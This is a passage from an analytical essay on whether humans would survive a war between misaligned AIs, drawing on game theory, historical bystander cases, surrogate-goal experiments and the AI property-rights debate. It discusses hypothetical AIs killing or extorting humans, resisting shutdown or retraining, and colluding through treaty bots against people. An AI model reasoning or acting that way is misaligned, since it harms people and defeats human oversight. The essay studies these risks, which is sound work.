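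Working for an AI can turn a bystander into something close to an enemy civilian. If A relies on ten million workers and B relies on another ten million, each can hurt the other by killing its workers, which makes retaliation in kind possible again. But being useful to one AI also makes those workers a target for the other, and the arrangement would not protect the billions of people who work for neither.

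The same problem is more acute for human allies. An AI still too weak to win alone might court governments and armies and treat their people well. It would then have a stake in their survival for as long as it needed them, but this would also give its rival a reason to kill them.

### Data centres among people

Data centres in cities endanger the people around them, but in a war between two AIs they could also protect those people. If A and B both rely on computers in the same city, neither will want to destroy it. If they rely on computers in different cities, they might agree not to attack urban data centres, which would benefit the residents even though the agreement was meant to protect the computers.

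This protection covers people only against weapons that also damage machines, so it wouldn't stop an engineered disease. A disease would hurt the rival only if it needed people to run its power plants and cooling systems, so each step towards automating that work removes both a reason to kill people and a reason to keep them alive. An AI that expects a long war would also have good reason to move its computers somewhere safer, and the city would then lose whatever protection the computers gave it.

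If the AIs have no such ties to a city, they could still agree on a boundary around it. But each AI would keep that boundary only for the reasons it would keep any other rule about bystanders.

### Outside enforcers

If an outsider takes f from an AI in every round in which it disregards people, the required δ falls to 1 − (s + f − k)/a. A penalty therefore protects people as much as a stake of the same size, even if the AI has no interest in people.

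Human states are the obvious candidates to punish an AI for killing bystanders. Early in a war between misaligned AIs, they might still control power grids, chip factories and nuclear weapons. In Thompson's simplest model, a misaligned AI trades with people instead of robbing them if it expects them to punish theft, and they will punish it only if punishing it would hurt them less than accepting the loss. A government whose own citizens were dying would easily meet that condition, provided it still had the power to punish. A distant government might decide that punishing an AI for killing another country's citizens was too dangerous. A government also can't keep punishing an AI that has already destroyed it.

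An aligned AI could survive the first attack and would count human deaths as losses, so its threats would be more believable than those of an indifferent AI. *The Polarity Problem* gives an example in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one system takes over, there is a 10% chance that it is friendly to people, whereas if there are a great many, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side. People might then also influence events as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

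The calculation assumes that the chances are independent. If developers all train their systems in similar ways, one flaw could affect nearly every system, and there might be no friendly tenth. An aligned AI would also have to survive the war. It would bear the burden of sparing people while its enemies did not, and it would lose ground whenever they exploited its restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI that starts out aligned may not stay that way if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

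AIs might also have a stake in sparing humans because they fear what other AIs would conclude if they destroyed a weak group. This stake doesn't require them to care about humans or have any use for them, but it would need to be worth more than k to every AI that could break the rule.

### When only one AI cares

The two sides are unlikely to have equal stakes in human survival. Suppose A's stake is 1 and B's is 0, with the advantage still 2 and the cost of sparing people still 0.2. B gets 3 when both spare people and 3.2 when neither does, so B is better off without the rule. A gets 4 when both spare people and 3.2 when neither does, so it can pay B to hold back and still gain. Any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 per round leaves both better off than if neither spared people. If A pays 0.5 at the end of each round in which B has spared people, each gets 3.5 and needs a δ of 0.85, just as if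 both had a stake of 0.5.

If A will make concessions to save human lives, people benefit as long as B only wants compensation for the trouble of working around them. But once B knows this, it also has a reason to threaten people it would otherwise have ignored. It can move weapons towards a city with no military value because A would give up territory to save it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion normally needs some credible commitment to carrying out the threat, because doing so often leaves the extorter worse off and gains nothing once the victim has refused. In the bystander game, B doesn't need that commitment. If A refuses B's demands, B does better by disregarding people anyway, so A has good reason to believe the threat. A may then keep giving in, and each concession strengthens B. Or A may stop caring about people, or at least try to convince B that it has.

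In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes how an AI that learns human preferences could attract threats to violate them, such as threats to kill people. Baumann proposes giving the AI an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A rival could then try to extort the AI by threatening to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill people. If the AI refused and the rival carried out its threat, nobody would die.

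The trick works only if the rival believes that the AI cares about the sphere. The sphere must also be about as easy to threaten as human lives, or the rival will go back to threatening people. The rival may also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. And the AI may still give in and hand over resources, since the trick is meant to make threats harmless to people rather than to stop the threats.

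Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build this into agents that run on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an agent's owner, for instance by promising to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless the owner leaves a market. In a second version of each scenario, the threat was to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the agent to give in to the second threat exactly as often as to the first.

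Simply telling the model to do this worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. A model first checks whether the message threatens to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten message without seeing the original, so it can't be influenced by knowing that the threat is harmless. This procedure also changed the agent's behaviour least in other situations.

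These agents were bargaining over money, and none of them had a rival trying to find out what they really cared about. An AI at war that cares about humans would have to convince its enemy that its surrogate goal is real, perhaps by letting the enemy inspect a copy of it, and the enemy might prefer real hostages. A surrogate goal can also deflect only threats that B makes to put pressure on A. If B wants the river that a city drinks from, it will take the river whatever surrogate goal A has adopted.

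## What happened to outsiders in other people's wars

Neutral countries, small states between large rivals, colonial subjects and villagers in civil wars have all been caught in fights between powers that lost little when bystanders died. None of them was in quite the same position as humans among warring AIs, because even a conqueror who despised the people in his path usually wanted their food, labour or taxes. We can still use their histories to examine whether law, usefulness or the power to retaliate does most to keep bystanders alive.

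### Neutral countries and neutral ships

In a treaty of 1839, the great powers, including Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Germany invaded anyway on 4 August 1914, because its plan to beat France within weeks required going around the French border forts. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that the invasion was a wrong that Germany would make good once it had reached its military goal. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer count about 5,500 Belgian civilians whom German troops deliberately killed in the first months of the war.

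The treaty had some effect. French generals had also considered marching into Belgium at the start of a war, but their government ruled it out, mainly because it would have put British support at risk. Germany's leaders worried less about Britain, since they expected to win before its small army could make much difference.

The Netherlands was neutral too, and an earlier version of the German plan would have sent troops through its southern tip. Dutch neutrality survived because Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, dropped that part of the plan. He expected a British blockade and wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could keep importing goods.

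At sea, the safety of neutral passengers depended on how much Germany feared the United States. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing almost 1,200 people, 128 of them American. In August another sank the *Arabic*, killing about forty. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online says that Germany feared President Wilson would break off relations, and that it also wanted Britain to look like the only power violating neutral rights. In September Germany promised that its submarines would warn passenger ships before attacking them and give civilians half an hour to get off any vessel.

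The promise lasted six months, until a submarine torpedoed the ferry *Sussex* in March 1916, killing about fifty people. In the speech published as *Wilson on the Sussex Case* (1916), the president threatened to break off diplomatic relations unless Germany changed its methods. Germany responded with the Sussex pledge, recorded in the State Department's *German reply of May 4, 1916*. It promised that its submarines would stop and search merchant ships before sinking them and provide for the safety of the people on board. Germany wanted the United States to make Britain relax its blockade in return, but Washington replied that it took the promise as unconditional.

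Germany mostly kept to the new policy for nearly nine months. It built many more submarines in that time, so it was giving up more by keeping the pledge. The head of its naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could arrive in strength. On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking ships without warning, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States entered the war in April. Submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping that month, but Britain then organised its merchant ships into convoys and did not give in.

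Wilson's threat works like f in the bystander game, the penalty an outsider imposes on a side that disregards people. Germany's commanders came to believe that they could win before the penalty hurt them, so it no longer deterred them. An AI that expected to finish its war in a week might discount a human government's threats in the same way.

Norway could not make a comparable threat. It stayed neutral throughout the First World War but lost around 2,000 sailors and about half of its merchant tonnage, mostly to Germany. Its ships were useful to Britain, which gave Germany a reason to sink them.

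The same law of neutrality applied across Europe in 1940, with very different results.

| Neutral state | What Germany wanted from it | Could Germany get this without invading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Airfields on the way to Norway | Not reliably | Germany invaded in April 1940 |
| Norway | Harbours, and a safe sea route for Swedish iron ore | Not reliably, as Britain might land first | Germany invaded in April 1940 |
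| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | A way into France, and bases against Britain | No | Germany invaded in May 1940 |
| Sweden | Iron ore, and railways to Norway | Yes | Sweden stayed out of the war |
| Switzerland | Rail links to Italy, and foreign currency in exchange for gold | Yes | Switzerland stayed out of the war |

Sweden sold Germany up to ten million tons of ore a year and let German soldiers make about two million journeys on its railways. It stopped the troop traffic in August 1943, when Germany was losing. Switzerland bought over a billion francs' worth of German gold. It also mobilised more than 400,000 soldiers from a population of about four million and prepared to blow up its Alpine railway tunnels. German officers drew up plans for an invasion in 1940, but Hitler never ordered one.

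Historians disagree over how much the Swiss army deterred Germany and how much Swiss trade made an invasion pointless. The tunnels mattered for both deterrence and trade, because Germany wanted to use them and an invasion would have destroyed them. People who could still shut down an AI's power supply might protect themselves in a similar way, though only until the AI built its own. Neutral countries also have governments and armies that can join the other side, which humans among warring AIs might soon lack.

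### States that lay between two rivals

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has studied what she calls state death, in which a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

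Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger. Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that they were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after accounting for power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This is the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war, but here the harm falls on a third party. For example, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

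Norway in 1940 shows that a country at war may invade a neutral one with little hostility toward it. Britain laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April to stop ore ships bound for Germany, and had troops ready to land if Germany reacted. Germany invaded the next day. Hitler had at first preferred a neutral Norway, but he ordered the invasion because he feared Britain would get there first. Sweden and Switzerland may have been safer partly because, from the summer of 1940, Germany and its partners almost surrounded them and no rival was in a position to seize them first.

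*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) found strong support for Fazal's explanation of the pattern, and none for the alternative that quarrels over land both make neighbours into rivals and kill the states between them. It also found that buffer states lose more of their wars. The chapter belongs to a wider study by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, whose *How States Die* counts political entities that governed territory without diplomatic recognition. This gives him far more deaths to examine, and he finds that stronger states did not survive longer. Fazal likewise found only a tenuous link between power and survival. A middling ability to fight back may therefore protect a bystander less than the Swiss example suggests.

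Two AIs could face the same problem over an inhabited region with good sites for power stations. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but each would have reason to move in before the other did. If the region mattered enough, even an AI that placed some value on the inhabitants might move in first.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed because it saw stable borders as good for its own security. Some governments kept the norm because they had no wish for more land, others because they feared punishment, and many because they believed that fights over territory led to large wars. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Tanisha Fazal*, 2014), she said she did not necessarily expect the norm to last forever.

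The destruction of a state is a much smaller loss than the death of its people, and survivors can sometimes restore the state. The Polish people survived the loss of theirs, which was restored in 1918, and about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 also came back. Conquerors usually wanted living subjects, but an AI that wanted only land might leave nobody alive to restore a state.

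### Wars that spared the great powers

The norm against conquest protected borders better than it protected the people inside them. Fazal notes that governments that could no longer take a neighbour's land sometimes prolonged that neighbour's civil war instead, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. The Cold War's best-known limits also left gaps in the protection of civilians.

During the Korean War, Chinese and American cities stayed safe, but American aircraft dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs on Korea, more than they had dropped in the Pacific during the Second World War. In May 1953 they broke dams that supplied water to North Korean rice fields. By most estimates, two to three million Koreans died, the majority of them civilians.

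The United States also took care not to provoke China or the Soviet Union over Vietnam. For most of the war it kept its bombers away from a strip along the Chinese border, and it did not mine the port of Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded, until 1972. In 1995 Vietnam's government announced that almost two million civilians had died. A study that year by the demographer Charles Hirschman and colleagues estimated about a million Vietnamese deaths between 1965 and 1975, including soldiers.

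Laos comes closer to being a bystander. In 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union, China, North Vietnam and ten other governments signed an agreement on its neutrality. North Vietnam and the United States both broke the agreement, and neither had much to fear from Laos. North Vietnam went on moving troops and supplies through the country, and the United States dropped more than two million tons of bombs on it.

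Most Koreans and Vietnamese were not strictly bystanders, because their own governments were fighting and their own armies did much of the killing. The great powers also had some stake in their allies' survival, but it did not always restrain them. The United States dropped several times as many bombs on South Vietnam, which it was defending, as on the North. Two AIs that spared each other's core data centres could likewise fight for years in places that neither valued much.

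### People whom the rules left out

Some limits on war excluded outsiders in writing. The 1899 Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* banned bullets that spread out inside the body and tear larger wounds. It applied only in wars between governments that had accepted it, and it lapsed as soon as a government that had not accepted it joined in. Such clauses were common at the time. This one let a government use the bullets on anyone who had never signed without breaking its word to the other signatories.

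Britain had used expanding bullets on the north-western frontier of India and in Sudan. Its delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that they were necessary against "savage races" because an ordinary bullet would not stop their charging fighters. A Russian delegate objected that this was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. The other governments gave up little, since few of their armies used such bullets. Even Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who campaigned for the ban, thought the bullets might be excusable against "fanatical barbarians".

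Later that year, Britain went to war with the Boers of southern Africa, who were mostly of European descent. Britain had not signed the declaration, but it went back to ordinary bullets, and the *Daily Mail* praised the change. The choice of bullets seems to have depended more on whether the British regarded the enemy as equals than on what they had signed.

Ethiopia and Italy had both accepted the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas, but from December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, which burned soldiers, farmers and livestock. Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the alleged use of expanding bullets. Ethiopia had no gas to use in return. The League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. The League dropped the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. Britain and France had the means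 to punish Italy, but they wanted its help against Germany. Human governments might likewise hold back from punishing an AI if they needed its help against another.

The East African campaign of the First World War is probably the closest human parallel to a war between indifferent powers. Britain, Belgium and Portugal fought Germany there from 1914 to 1918 over colonies whose inhabitants had no say. A small German force avoided defeat for four years, largely to tie down Allied troops who might otherwise have gone to Europe. The region had few usable roads, and insects killed pack animals, so both sides made people carry their supplies.

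Hay and Burke (2025), in *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18*, estimate that 88,285 East Africans died in British service. About 83,000 of them were carriers and other labourers, most of whom the authorities had forced to serve. The total combines recorded deaths with estimates of deaths from influenza and among missing men. Some 136,000 carriers deserted or went missing, and Hay and Burke assume they died at the same rate as the carriers whose fate is known, which adds 19,312 deaths. The more familiar figure of 100,000 comes from a historian who counted 42,476 deserters and missing men as dead. Neither figure includes Africans who died serving Germany.

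The armies could not have moved without their carriers, but officers still did not look after them. By Hay and Burke's figures, 11.5% of enlisted carriers died, compared with 9.2% of African soldiers. Disease and exhaustion killed far more carriers than combat did. 1914-1918-online reports that carriers had fewer than 13,000 hospital beds in October 1917, and most were too far from the front to reach. Being useful protects a worker only if replacing him is harder than keeping him alive, and the colonial authorities could always round up more men.

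People who stayed in their villages fared no better. In German East Africa, according to the Africa Research Institute, the colonial troops seized crops and animals without payment and forced some 300,000 men, women and children to carry loads. In parts of the country nobody could sow or harvest in 1916 and 1917 while 150,000 Allied troops pursued the Germans. Famine followed, and then influenza. 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Africa)* (2015) gives an estimate of 365,500 civilian deaths in East Africa. The figure is rough because researchers obtained it by projecting how large the population would have been in peacetime. According to the same article, the victors would probably have divided up Germany's colonies after the war even if nobody had fought in Africa.

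Both sides wanted to rule these villagers afterwards, and neither was trying to exterminate them. The villagers died because the armies needed their food and labour immediately. An AI that urgently needed resources could treat people the same way, and it might have less use for the survivors than the armies did.

### Armed groups competing for the same people

In many civil wars, several armed groups fight over the same villages. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas asked why some villages suffer so much more than others. He distinguishes selective violence, which targets people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets everyone in a place. Selective violence requires information, and armed groups usually get it from residents who denounce their neighbours.

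This implies that selective killing should be most common where one side is dominant but not secure. A side with full control has little need to kill, because hardly anyone dares to help its enemy. Where the two sides are evenly matched, each side suspects many people but has few informers, since anyone who denounces a neighbour may face revenge from the other side. Kalyvas found support for this prediction in evidence from villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war there in 1943 and 1944.

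Two evenly matched AIs might not give people this kind of safety. An AI that could read phone records or watch a town through its cameras wouldn't need informers, so people's fear of the rival would no longer keep information from it. Kalyvas also argues that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire because people flee to whichever side can protect them, but this matters only to a group that needs those people.

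The arrival of a new armed group is especially dangerous for civilians. Using monthly data on African conflicts from 1989 to 2010, Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman (2015) found in *Competing for the Crown* that existing rebel groups attacked civilians more when a new rival appeared. A newcomer threatens their hold on resources and reduces what each can expect from victory or a peace deal. Attacks on civilians also rose while rebel groups were fighting one another. These spikes followed changes in the competition; having several groups in a war was not enough to produce them. Dorff et al. (2023), in *Network competition and civilian targeting*, describe the problem as particularly severe where many groups are fighting and their number keeps changing.

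If AIs behaved like these groups, people would be in most danger whenever a new system entered the war or an existing one split into factions. Building another AI to protect humanity after the fighting had started could therefore put people in greater danger.

Some evidence points the other way. *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* examines 290 militant organisations between 1970 and 2018, and attacks by the Islamic State in Syria. It finds that as fighting between groups becomes extreme, they devote a smaller share of their attacks to conspicuous strikes on soft civilian targets. Its explanation is that such fighting drains a group's resources and makes it depend more on local people, who would turn against it if it committed atrocities. A group that attacks its rival directly also no longer needs to outdo it in shocking the public.

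The two results conflict less than they seem to. A group that attacks more often can kill more civilians even if a smaller share of its attacks is on civilian targets. The studies also cover different situations, the first when a rival arrives and the second when fighting between rivals becomes severe. The restraint in the second study comes from needing civilians for supplies, shelter or information, but AIs with automated factories would need them much less.

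### Protection for people who could not hit back

Belgians under German occupation in the First World War could not retaliate against anyone, yet both sides let an outside organisation feed them. Belgium imported most of its food, Britain was blockading the coast, and Germany refused to supply the civilians under its rule. Herbert Hoover's Commission for Relief in Belgium brought in food for about nine million people in Belgium and northern France. Britain let the Commission's ships through the blockade, and Germany agreed not to seize their cargo. German submarines still sank some of the ships, but the programme lasted through the war.

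Sympathy for Belgium was strong in Britain and America and helped pay for the food. For the British and German governments, American opinion probably mattered at least as much as sympathy. Both wanted American goodwill, and neither wanted to be the one that starved the Belgians. Germany also gained a calmer population behind its front line without having to feed it. No outsider with comparable influence took up the cause of the East African villagers who starved in the same war.

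NATO's commanders in Afghanistan had a different reason for restraint. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses, arguing that NATO would lose the war if it alienated the population. The United Nations counted 596 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces that year, 28% fewer than in 2008. Afghan villagers couldn't bomb NATO countries, but they could join the Taliban or tell it where NATO soldiers were. Their usefulness protected them, because each side needed their cooperation.

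Humanitarian law has also moved away from rules that protect only fellow signatories. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against civilians under an army's control and set minimum standards for civil wars, in which one side is not a state. Most international lawyers now think the ban on expanding bullets binds every government, including in civil wars. The United States disagrees and considers the bullets illegal only if their purpose is to cause needless injury.

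This is evidence that a rule made for equals can spread to outsiders. The rule spread partly because of moral conviction, helped by journalists who published accounts of the wounds and by governments that did not want to look barbaric. But the ban on these bullets spread easily because armies had little use for them against each other. States have a worse record of keeping rules that get in the way of winning. Morrow found that they complied less with the rules on civilians than with those on any other subject he studied.

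Some rebels have voluntarily accepted the laws of war. In 1960 the provisional government of the Algerian rebels fighting for independence from France formally joined the Geneva Conventions. Since 2000 dozens of armed groups have signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines drawn up by the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. In *Wars of Law* (2018), Fazal argues that rebels who want their own state are less likely than other rebels to attack civilians, because they need existing states to recognise them. The Islamic State, by contrast, rejected the system of states and advertised its massacres.

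A rebel group of this kind spares people because others who can give it something are watching. Its restraint can fail if it can kill in secret or concludes that recognition will never come. An AI might likewise protect civilians to win the support of human governments while they still had something to offer. Once the AIs no longer needed anything from humans, this incentive would remain only if other AIs cared how an AI treated people who were of no use to it.

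## Would destroying humans make other AIs fear they are next?

An AI that has no use for people and no concern for them might still spare them because of what other AIs would conclude if it didn't. According to the precedent argument, destroying one weak group would make every other AI fear being next. The argument has four premises:

1. Many AIs of unequal power coexist, and none of them can defeat all the others.
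2. They need secure rights among themselves, because without them no AI can safely work, invest or trade.
3. The easiest rule for them to settle on is one that protects everybody, humans included.
4. Breaking that rule for humans would weaken it for every AI that may itself be weak or obsolete one day.

If all four are true, even an indifferent AI has a stake in human survival. The size of the stake depends on how much killing people would raise the AI's own risk of losing everything.

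### From shared law to AI property rights

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He thought it mattered more that robots and people live under the same law than that robots have the right values, which experts at a workshop had mostly agreed was essential. Someone choosing a country to retire to worries less about whether the residents share their values than about whether the residents will rob them. Humanity will be in a similar position once robots far outmatch people. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably on what they own.

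Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, first thought that law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but later partly changed her mind. In her account, law works because a very large group commits in advance to help whoever is attacked in a smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to turn that majority against a minority has to recruit many members without one of them reporting the plot. Success would also endanger the plotters, because they would belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of them could be in the next minority.

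Grace saw a weakness in this argument. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, others may see robbing them as a special case and not expect it to happen again. She therefore thought people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and in much more danger if robots and people had separate laws.

Guive Assadi turned these ideas into a proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, wants AIs to have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. They would then have something to lose if the property system collapsed. He would limit these rights to AIs whose goals stay much the same across situations, and he didn't think the models of early 2026 qualified.

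Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property also work and invest less, so the states that took the wealth would have less to buy with it.

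Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry without compensation and eliminate private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Russia's two largest cities lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a ruinous world war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

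Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), propose similar rights for a different reason. Under present law, a company owns its AI and will want to shut it down or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. The AI has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be left to sue. Enforceable contracts to trade ordinary goods would help, because both sides get richer from each exchange, such as computing power for a new medicine, and a war would end the trade.

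Salib and Goldstein think AIs would spare people in order to keep trading with them, and that people will have something to sell for longer than many commentators expect. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even once people contribute nothing and live entirely on rents and dividends, because robbing them would still alarm every other owner.

### How many AIs would be watching?

Assadi accepts that an AI that could do everything it needed alone would have no reason to care whom it frightened. But he puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in AI software at 5–10%, and expects AIs to overtake people one skill at a time while working alongside them. His examples of uneven ability, such as models that could solve olympiad problems but couldn't book a flight, date from around the start of 2026, and models have improved quickly since. He estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement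 at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

The precedent argument works best when there are many AIs, most of them weaker than the leaders and unsure how the leaders will treat them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a hard question whether several comparable AIs will exist at all. In a war between AIs, several do exist, but there may still be too few for the argument to work well. Grace noted that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined would find it easier to organise a takeover than millions would. If A and B are the only AIs that matter, each already expects the other to destroy it if it can, so B learns little about A by watching A kill people.

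The AIs must also own property separately. Ten thousand copies of one model that all pursue the same goal would gain little by protecting each copy's property from the others. A war between two such groups would involve many AIs but only two parties that could feel threatened.

### Could AIs protect only the useful?

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, in February 2026, Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about whom AIs would protect. Assadi described a world with humans at the bottom, then weak "A" AIs, middling "B" AIs and very capable "C" AIs. If the stronger AIs got rid of humans, the A AIs would see that they were now the weakest group. Filan objected that the A AIs needn't worry as long as they were doing useful work. AIs could adopt a rule that protects everyone who contributes something, which would exclude people who contributed nothing.

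Assadi replied that the A AIs won't stay useful. Newer systems will replace them, and they will then live on their savings, as people would. A rule that lets the strong kill the useless would therefore be bad for them too.

This argument works only if AIs keep becoming obsolete. Filan pointed out that progress might eventually stop, leaving some AIs that nothing could improve on. AIs may also be easier to upgrade than people, in which case an old AI could stay employed. Assadi speculated in reply that an AI could lose its job to changing fashions even if technology stood still, and added that people might be upgraded too.

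A known final generation of AIs would weaken the fear of being next, just as a known final round weakens cooperation in a repeated game. The most advanced AIs would have no successors to fear, so they could rob the generation before them. That generation, expecting to be robbed anyway, would have less reason to set a good example. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the AIs deciding what to do about people. The fear can persist if no AI knows whether it belongs to the last generation.

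Assadi also suggests that AIs that never expect to become obsolete may depend on others that do. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones doing 40%. Killing humans might frighten the weaker AIs into refusing to work for the same wages. Filan replied that the top AIs could kill them too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their own data centres before they could be captured. But if small, cheap models are the best tools for repetitive jobs, the top AIs would only have to build more of them.

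The threatened strike gives the top AIs a reason to reassure the weaker AIs that work for them, but they could do that without sparing humans. They could guarantee the savings of every AI that has ever worked for them. The weaker AIs would have to decide whether to believe this guarantee, and the killing of humans would give them a reason to doubt it only if they saw humans as similar to themselves.

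### Could AIs protect only AIs?

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that two AIs could take everything people own and still respect each other's property, just as one farmer who sees another take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the man is a thief. *on owning galaxies* likewise argues that many unaligned AIs might recognise one another's property, but that people would not be parties to their treaties.

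The rule "No AI takes from another AI" is as short and clear as "no gas", and the AIs give up less under it than under a rule that also covers eight billion people. Grace warned about this kind of boundary.

Assadi doubts the boundary would matter so much. Most possible divisions of the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and wars seldom end in extermination. If people and AIs had worked in the same firms for decades, coalitions might include both. He thinks denying AIs any rights is what would make humans against AIs the obvious division, because slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people.

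The treatment of animals is a harder case for Assadi because, as Filan pointed out, people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting a bad example for AIs. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas people can understand one from an AI. He compares people with a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon despite knowing nothing of its corporate structure. He adds that animals don't respect the rule either, since many kill. He also argues that most people have never considered that more powerful minds might judge them by how they treat weaker ones, whereas every AI will know that newer AIs are coming.

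We can roughly check that last reply against people who have considered it. Filan has the impression that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi said he might go back to being vegetarian because of the argument. If the fear of being next has so little effect on people who take it seriously, it may not restrain AIs much either, although AIs might plan further ahead and be less attached to their habits.

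The ice cream seller also has protections that people might not have. He and Amazon are subject to the same courts and police, and Amazon's managers are human beings who could end up selling ice cream. The supplement offers a less reassuring comparison, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. The human residents would predictably take over, though nobody can say when.

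### What conquerors took

Assadi argues that even conquerors with far better technology rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after the British Raj had ended. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. According to one story, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead.

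These cases show that people survive when they are worth taxing, as most conquered people were. The precedent argument is supposed to explain why people would survive even when they are useless, and none of these cases shows that. In this account, the Mongols spared the Chinese for the revenue, without considering how other conquerors would interpret a massacre.

The Cherokee case comes closer to a test. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and planned to acquire the land this freed through sales that Assadi calls semi-coerced. Many Cherokee took up farming, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them anyway and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because tribes further west learned that they couldn't trust the United States, and the wars against them became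 more costly.

The broken treaties set a precedent that frightened other Native American nations. White settlers didn't conclude that the government would take their farms next, since they could see who was losing land and why. The precedent mattered to people who resembled the victims, and most of them were too weak to stop the next breach. Another page of the supplement, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, cites such broken treaties as evidence that people often break agreements when one side is much more powerful.

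Assadi finds Tasmania the most troubling case. Its people had been cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology. They had no government that Europeans could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in the early nineteenth century and sent most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters live today. Assadi thinks this case differs from the others because the gap in technology was enormous and the two groups had never shared a system of property.

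The gap between people and AIs could eventually be even larger, so Assadi's hope depends on the shared history. People and AIs would have to live under the same property law long enough for the AIs' own wealth to depend on it. If AIs go to war before anyone has given them rights, as could easily happen, they will have no such system to protect.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one theft makes the next more likely. He suggested a 0.5% chance that any given AI would start taking human property. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 500 AIs, it is about 92%. Adding AIs increases the number of potential offenders as well as the number of witnesses to a breach. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

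### How AIs might bind one another

People rely on broad rules about property partly because they can't see into each other's minds, but AIs may have other ways to establish trust. The table draws on proposals from the supplement, Assadi's and Filan's discussion, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*.

| Method | What the AIs would gain | How it could fail | Could people take part? |
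|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting each other's minds | Each could check whether the other plans to cheat | Neural networks are hard to read, even for the AI that runs on one | Only crudely, through brain scans |
| A treaty bot, an AI that the parties build together to enforce a deal | They would no longer have to trust each other | One party could hide a back door in it | Probably not, since people couldn't check the design |
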